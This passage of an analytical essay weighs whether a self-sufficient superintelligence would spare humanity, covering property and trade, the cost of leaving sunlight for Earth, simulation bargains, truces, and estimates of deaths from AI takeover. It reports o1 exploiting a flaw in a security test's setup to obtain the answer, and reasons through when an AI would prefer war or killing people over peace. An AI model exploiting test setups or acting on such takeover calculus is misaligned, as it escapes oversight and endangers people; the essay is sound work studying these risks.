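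One reader found Humman so unlikeable that he seemed like a straw man. In a separate comment, Lermen linked to his own post as proof that people at Google DeepMind do argue this way. That was unfair to Krier, who had said comparative advantage wouldn't be enough.

### People as owners

Smith's essay assumes that people own the AI, and one of his worries is that they might stop owning it. Wages matter much less to someone with property. In the ten-watt example, a person who owned one kilowatt of computing would receive 1,000 units of X a day without working, a hundred times the wage. The income from 100 watts would be enough to pay for food.

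Restrepo expects nearly all income to go to the owners of computing. He suggests that governments could tax that income to pay everyone a basic income, or treat computing as a public resource, like land, and share out the returns. Either policy would support people in an economy that didn't need their work.

People's share of property could also shrink without anyone stealing from them. Suppose AIs are allowed to own property, start with 1% of all wealth, and save so much that their wealth grows 20% a year while people's grows 5%. After about 34 years the AIs would own half of everything. People would be five times as rich as at the start, but the AIs could outbid them for land and energy. Someone who had sold a farm early might not be able to buy another, though anyone who had kept one could still live on it.

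All of this assumes that courts and police protect the owners. A share in a data centre is worth something only if the company has to pay the dividend. In the formal models, everyone buys what they want at the market price, and nobody takes it by force. An AI that could take a farm by force would not need to buy it, just as settlers backed by an army did not need to buy land.

Governments might also protect ordinary owners less carefully once machines did all the work. A government that depends on its people for taxes and soldiers has a practical reason to keep them reasonably content. If nearly all its revenue came from data centres and machines did its policing, it would keep them content only out of kindness or because voters could still remove it.

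### People as customers

People with money can also keep each other in work, as Tabarrok and Albrecht expect them to.

Restrepo is sceptical that people would still prefer the human touch. He imagines a team of superhuman AI therapists who know the patient perfectly, never get tired and are available at any hour, and asks who would still insist on a human one. He also asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from the best medical AI because it wasn't human.

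His examples work well for services that people buy for the result, such as a cure, but not for things they value because a particular person, or any person, did them. Parents at a school play wouldn't be happier if a better actor replaced their child, and no amount of computing would change that. Such work violates Restrepo's assumption that a finite amount of computing can replace people in every job, so his limit on wages doesn't apply to it. If people always spent 1% of their income on human performers, the performers' earnings would grow in proportion to that income.

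But the buyers have to be human, or at least share human tastes, and they need something to spend. A hundred people could keep busy selling each other songs and haircuts, but they would still need food, so they would have to own some farmland or sell something to whoever did.

People in Restrepo's zone without AGI would also need enough land and energy. With these, they could live roughly as people do now, working for each other and selling nothing to the machines outside. A limit on data centres, like the one Smith wants, could stop the AI economy from taking that land and energy for as long as people could enforce it.

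## What a self-sufficient superintelligence could still want from people

People who owned enough land and energy could live without selling anything to machines, but only while they could stop the machines from taking the land. Suppose they no longer can, and that a superintelligence can make and maintain everything it uses without the power engineers and chip makers AI depends on today. It might still leave people alone if it gained more by doing so than it gave up.

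### Seventy-seven dollars

Yudkowsky aimed his sunlight argument at people who want to speed up AI and say that superintelligences will ignore Earth because the solar system is so big. The collectors he imagines around the Sun would form a Dyson shell, and Earth would freeze unless the AI left a hole for sunlight.

The hole would let through only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius r of about 6.4 million metres, at a distance d of about 150 billion metres. It catches πr² of a sphere of light whose area is 4πd², so its share is r²/(4d²). The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.

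Arnault could give a stranger $77 without noticing, but he won't do it unless he wants to. If he spent his whole fortune on random things at $77 each, he could buy about 2.2 billion of them, and any particular thing would almost certainly not be among them. Likewise, an AI that left the hole open would get slightly less of whatever it wanted, and the size of the rest of the solar system gives it no reason to accept that loss.

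This refutes the claim Yudkowsky was attacking. But because keeping humans alive would take few of the AI's resources, even a very weak reason to do it could be enough. Yudkowsky accepts this, and calculates that at 100 watts per person, 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive "if Something wanted to do that to us".

His argument also depends on the AI wanting all of the Sun's light, not just a few gigawatts. His simplest reason for expecting this is commercial. If a company built an AI that went off into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, it would consider that AI a failure and build another.

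He also describes a security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a second mistake in the test's setup and used it to start the program and get the answer from it. This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but a persistent model doesn't necessarily seek unlimited resources. Yudkowsky's better argument is that an AI with a hundred different goals would keep seeking energy if a little more would always help with even one of them.

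### What it would cost to leave people alone

Leaving Earth alone could mean forgoing fuel as well as sunlight. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, partly a response to Grace, Nate Soares argues that an indifferent AI would burn the biosphere for energy. He recalls, from a figure he hasn't rechecked in years, that burning a square metre of living things gives about ten times as much energy as collecting sunlight on that square metre for a day. If so, the whole biosphere would yield as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in ten days, which the Sun gives off in about 0.4 milliseconds. That much energy might matter to an AI in its first weeks of expansion, but would hardly matter to one with a Dyson shell.

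Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to Soares that delay would probably be a bigger loss to an AI than either. AIs that built factories as fast as possible would wreck the climate long before anybody finished a Dyson shell. He guessed that keeping Earth fit for people would slow them down by about a month. He thought that, in total, an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone.

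The table converts several possible costs into shares of Arnault's fortune, based on a population of eight billion and a solar output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.

| What the AI gives up | Share of its resources | Share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The energy in everyone's food | 2 in 10¹⁵ | 0.04 cents |
| Sunlight to grow the food, if crops store 1% of it | 2 in 10¹³ | 4 cents |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 in 10¹⁰ | $77 |
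| A month, if it values the next 10 billion years equally | 8 in 10¹² | $1.40 |
| A month, if it discounts the future at 5% a year | 4 in 1,000 | $690 million |

A patient AI would lose even less from a month's delay than from forgoing the sunlight. An AI as impatient as a typical investor would lose nearly 500 million times as much from the same delay. Christiano mentions impatience as one reason an AI might not wait, but his range of a billionth to a trillionth seems to assume a patient AI. So an AI might have to give up almost nothing or quite a lot for people to survive, depending on its patience, a trait unrelated to whether it likes them.

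### "They will need us"

In 2012 Kaj Sotala asked readers of an online forum for help with a survey of ideas for dealing with dangerous AI. One of his categories was "They Will Need Us", the view that AI is no great risk because it will always need something that humans have. He was certain he had heard this often but had found only two sources. One was Samuel Butler, who argued in 1863 that machines would need people to help them reproduce.

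Sotala already had enough sources for the argument from trade. He wanted arguments that an AI would lose something irreplaceable by destroying humanity.

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that expecting AIs to trade with humans presumes the AIs would lack either the will or the opportunity to eliminate humans and create a better trading partner. Soares makes the same point with cows. He says people keep cows because nobody can yet turn the same materials into something more useful, and he expects the number of cows to collapse if people learn to grow good meat in laboratories.

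This is the replacement condition again, and the suggestions that Sotala's readers made have to meet it too.

### People as clues to aliens

One reader proposed that superintelligences would keep people in order to study human behavior. An AI that might one day meet aliens would want to know how evolved creatures behave, and humans are the most relevant example it has. The reader thought this applied even to an AI that only wanted to make as many gold atoms as possible, and that humans might remain informative for billions of years.

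Another reader thought that one generation of people would supply more than enough data. Basic sampling statistics support this for many questions. A random sample of 10,000 people is enough to estimate how common an opinion is to within about one percentage point. Asking all eight billion would remove that error but take 800,000 times as many interviews.

One critic suggested that the AI could also learn about evolved minds by examining its own history, designing new life forms, or raising and simulating small groups of humans. With such experiments, it could test an idea many times under different conditions, whereas humanity has only one history. Someone else pointed out that storing detailed scans of most people would take only a small fraction of the solar system's resources.

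The critics assumed that the scans and simulations would be good enough. Nobody has yet simulated a whole human brain, and an AI would need real people to check whether its simulated ones behaved correctly. But a few thousand people would probably be enough, and the AI could stop checking once it was satisfied with the simulations. Checking simulations of whole societies might take more people, although the AI could no longer learn much about how evolved creatures live by themselves from a society that a superintelligence had already taken over.

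One participant agreed that AIs would have a scientific interest in people but doubted that this interest would do people much good. An AI that wanted to reproduce history accurately would reproduce the short lives and the misery too. The participant also expected such research to use only a tiny part of the AI's resources, because each further study would teach the AI less. This second objection is weaker, because people would need only a tiny part of those resources.

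### Vinge's backup

A reader who had interviewed the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge for a book reported two more suggestions. Vinge said that if all the machines disappeared, people would build up to superintelligence again because it is in their nature, which would make humanity a kind of backup system. He also compared life to old software in which everything relies on everything else, so an AI would have trouble removing every dependency on people.

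The worry about dependencies is sensible, because an AI might believe it was self-sufficient and discover too late that it had relied on people for some obscure repair. But it could test this safely by running a separate colony of machines without human help while people were still alive elsewhere. If the colony thrived for long enough, the AI would no longer have this reason to keep people.

More machines are the obvious substitute for people as a backup. An AI could leave switched-off copies of itself deep underground, on the Moon and around other stars. These would survive most disasters that people could survive, and many others.

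The harder case is a flaw that every copy shares, such as a design mistake that shuts them all down after a thousand years. People wouldn't have that flaw. Vinge's critics could fairly say that the AI should be able to build a machine with a completely different design that wouldn't have it either, but an AI that didn't know what the flaw was couldn't be certain that the new design was free of it. Humans at least have a long record of surviving without machines.

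I think the bigger problem is that people might not build what the AI wants. An AI with its own goals would want a backup that pursues the same goals, but people who had just escaped from one superintelligence would have good reason to give the next one different goals, or not to build it at all. Soares treats the same ability to build a superintelligence as a reason for an AI to kill everybody, because people who have built one could build a rival. Vinge's suggestion works best for an AI that wants machines to exist and doesn't much care which ones.

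The backup argument has an advantage over the research argument because it could justify keeping more people. A few thousand people in a laboratory could answer questions about human nature, but they couldn't quickly rebuild a chip industry. A useful backup might need a large population with its own factories and universities, though those people would also be the most able to cause the superintelligence trouble.

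### A second opinion

Yudkowsky and Soares expect designed minds to offer more variety than humans do. They make a stronger, more general claim on their page If Anyone Builds It: "Happy, healthy, free people aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem."

They give no evidence about how varied designed minds would be. A designer that doesn't know its own blind spots can't simply leave them out of the next mind it makes. An AI might get around this by evolving minds at random instead of planning them, but its choice of starting point might still affect them all.

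Even so, variety is worth less when it comes from someone who is often wrong. Suppose an AI answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions and gets ten wrong. It can ask a person who is right 60% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to its own, or a second, equally accurate AI that shares nine of its ten mistakes.

| Adviser | Disagreements to recheck | Mistakes found | Rechecks per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
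| Person | 4,002 | 6 | 667 |
| Second AI | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The person finds six times as many mistakes, so real independence is valuable. But the AI has to recheck two-fifths of its answers to benefit from it. If it can recheck that many, it could probably recheck all of them and find those mistakes without the person.

People would be better advisers on what people want, but an AI that cared about that would already value people for another reason.

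### What other civilisations might pay

A superintelligence might one day meet powerful aliens, or AIs that aliens built, and some of them might care how it had treated its creators. They might trust it more if it had been kind, or pay it to hand people over.

Soares agrees that an AI might store complete records of people's brains and sell them to aliens. Someone asked why aliens would want humans if the AI didn't, then suggested that there may be many alien civilisations, so a few might care even if most didn't.

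Christiano also describes a bargain in which people or aliens who had kept control of their own AIs could simulate an AI that wrongly believed it had beaten its creators, and reward it with real resources if it behaved kindly. An AI that really had won couldn't be sure it wasn't in such a simulation. Suppose it thought the chance was one in a million, and the reward was a thousandth of the resources it might otherwise control. Kindness would be worth a billionth of those resources, or $170 on Arnault's scale, which is more than the $77 of sunlight.

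He also thinks an AI might be kind without any test. The universe may contain many agents that reason alike, and an AI could take its own decision as evidence of what the others will decide. If it gave a little to what other civilisations valued, it could expect similar agents elsewhere to do the same for its goals. Soares says this idea has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely.

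These arguments depend on very small probabilities that nobody can measure. Some civilisations might also reward an AI for using Earth for something else. I'd guess that more civilisations would object to an AI killing its creators than would insist on it, because any civilisation that builds powerful AI has reason to fear the same fate.

To save resources, an AI could also try to satisfy the buyers by scanning everyone, destroying the bodies and keeping the records until a buyer turned up. Most people would object to that. Whether it would work depends on what the buyers wanted. Some might pay only for living people whose lives had continued without interruption. Others might not think the people alive today mattered more than people they could create themselves, and would spend their money on something else.

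Participants in a related discussion disagreed about when the AI would have to decide whether to spare people. One suggested that it could keep them alive until it was clever enough to judge whether any bargain was real, and kill them then if it wasn't. That would let it put off giving up sunlight for them. Another thought that keeping people alive while the AI was still growing was most of the sacrifice, and that the AI would have to make it before knowing whether the bargain was real.

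Several people in these discussions dislike the whole line of argument for another reason. One of them wrote that relying on kind aliens means giving up on making AI safe, because little that people do now would affect whether relying on them works.

### Getting out of the way

People could also offer not to fight, like Grace's unskilled creature that gets out of the way. They can do this without being better than a machine at anything. An AI can't get the same benefit from a substitute, because only the people who might resist can agree not to.

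The offer is worth at most what the AI would lose by fighting. The AI would have to weigh that against the land and energy people would keep, and the risk that some would break the agreement. The reader's guess that between 0.1% and 20% of people would turn to sabotage amounts to between eight million and 1.6 billion people. He also thought the most obedient 1% of humanity might make good partners for an AI, but a bargain with them alone would still be a catastrophe for everyone else.

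Some invented figures show how the balance could change as an AI becomes stronger. Each figure is the AI's total losses, and sabotage always causes 40% of the losses that a war would.

| Cost to the AI | At first | Later | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 100 | 15 | 1 |
| Sabotage and guarding against it | 40 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Land and energy that people keep | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Peace in total | 50 | 16 | 10.4 |

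At first, the AI in this example would lose half as much from peace as from war. Later the two losses are nearly equal, and in the end it would lose much less from war. The damage people can do falls just as fast as the effort needed to beat them. The AI switches from peace to war because people keep using the same land and energy while the benefit of not fighting them shrinks.

People could improve their offer by using less. If they moved to artificial habitats that took only 0.5 units, the superintelligence would lose 0.9 units to peace in the end, still slightly less than it would lose to war. The energy in everyone's food is less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that falls on Earth, so people could in principle live on much less than they use now. But somebody would have to build the habitats, and people would have to agree to leave a planet they might reasonably regard as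 theirs.

Soares thinks sabotage is a smaller threat to an AI than the chance that people build a rival superintelligence. An AI that left people alone would have to make sure they never did, and he expects that it would find killing everyone easier than watching everyone. Carl Shulman, another researcher who writes about the long-term effects of AI, answered that several superintelligent guards per person would need few resources compared with what a human body uses. Even ten guards per person, each using a kilowatt, would take only about as much power as the sunlight needed to grow everyone's food.

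Shulman's answer seems right for an AI that already runs the solar system. An AI that has only just won control might not have 80 billion guards to spare, and a rival would be much more dangerous to it. So a truce would help the AI most at the time when lowering its guard would be most dangerous.

The economist Robin Hanson hopes that peace between humans and AIs would last even after humans could no longer fight. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he thinks the best protection is a legal system that both humans and AIs have an interest in upholding. Young people could join together and take old people's wealth, but they let the old retire and keep it, and AIs might let humanity do the same.

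But young people expect to be old themselves, and an AI won't become human. The nearest equivalent is an AI that expects a more powerful AI to replace it. One of Sotala's readers suggested that this would give it a reason to respect its own creators. That might influence AIs that come in generations, but it wouldn't influence one that could keep improving itself. Sotala and Yampolskiy also warn that much cleverer AIs could ruin people without violating their property rights, for example by talking them into a series of bad trades.

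### How much concern would be enough?

In *Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a small amount. The discussion so far largely supports the first claim. Research, backups and second opinions would at best give an AI a reason to keep a limited number of people, under conditions that suited the AI, and a truce becomes less valuable to the AI as it grows stronger. Only outside bargains might give it a lasting reason to keep everyone, and they are very speculative.

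Christiano mostly disputes the second claim. He argues that if sparing humanity takes a billionth of an AI's resources or less, even a very slight preference about people will matter more to the AI than the resources it could gain by killing them. People spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's yearly income, which is about $100, on protecting animals, helping strangers and honouring gods they don't believe in.

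In a later exchange he argued that an AI's preferences would probably be messy, like a person's, and that a mind with many separate preferences is quite likely to have one that favours weaker creatures. Humans evolved at least a little of this kindness. Developers also train AI to imitate people and reward it for treating them well, so he saw no reason to expect AI to end up a million times less kind than humans.

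Christiano's argument uses almost the same premise as Yudkowsky's argument about the sunlight, which is that a superintelligence would have a tangle of goals. Yudkowsky expects the tangle to include a goal that more energy would always serve, and Christiano expects it to include one that favours people. Both could be right, and the two goals would barely conflict, because satisfying the one that favours people would take less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

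Soares replied that he hadn't thought about this much, and that his post was only about an AI that didn't care at all. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he doesn't expect this to save humans. He thinks that getting an AI to care in the right way, even slightly, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable is almost as hard as making it entirely safe.

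He and Yudkowsky argue on their page that there are far more possible outcomes in which an AI does something else than outcomes in which it builds a flourishing human civilisation. That is true, but we can learn little about how likely each outcome is by counting them. There are also far more ways to arrange bricks in a heap than in a wall, yet a bricklayer still builds the wall. The likelihood depends on what training does to an AI's preferences, and neither side had much evidence about that.

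Christiano thought that an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He was most worried about AIs at war with each other. A few days' delay would hardly matter to the AIs as a group, but it could make one of them lose the war, so an AI that cared only slightly about people might not accept the delay. An AI that was still fairly weak might also kill a great many people during the takeover, to carry out a threat or because it had no safer way to stop them from resisting.

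A reader commenting on the sunlight argument, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, complained that Yudkowsky hadn't engaged with this case, and noted that Shulman agreed with nearly all of it. Other people's estimates have moved in Christiano's direction. One commenter on Soares's post put the chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, and later lowered it to about 20%. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* expects many deaths but considers human extinction unlikely. It calls the subject very speculative, and nobody in the debate can check these numbers.

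### Useful or valued

An AI that valued people for what they did would have a reason to replace them as soon as something else did it better. It would accept no substitute if it valued them as particular people, just as parents wouldn't exchange their child for one who gets better marks.

An AI could value humans as a kind of thing without valuing any particular person. Soares compares this to people who want to preserve nature but, if they had the power, might also want to end the suffering of wild animals, which would make nature very different. An AI that liked humans in this way might fill the planet with improved humans, and Soares wouldn't count that as sparing anybody.

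Christiano thinks people who care about cows usually care a little about what the actual cows want, not just about having better cows. But people still slaughter cows in enormous numbers because they get something substantial out of it. Slight concern protects the weak only when protecting them requires little sacrifice, so it matters a lot whether the AI is patient and whether it has rivals.

It also matters what the AI thinks it owes those it cares about. Soares imagines an AI that devotes a trillionth of its resources to granting people's wishes, and expects that only the most careful people would survive getting what they asked for. He also asks what such an AI should do for a baby, and whether satisfying the baby's preferences would include letting it grow up.

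Another commenter on his post suggested that an AI might respect others' boundaries. It would leave humans alone because they were already there, but it would have no desire for humans to exist and would never create any. The commenter thought AIs might pick up this habit from human culture and might then pass it on to the more powerful systems they designed. Such an AI would treat a planet of intelligent octopuses the same way, because the habit wouldn't depend on any special quality of humans.
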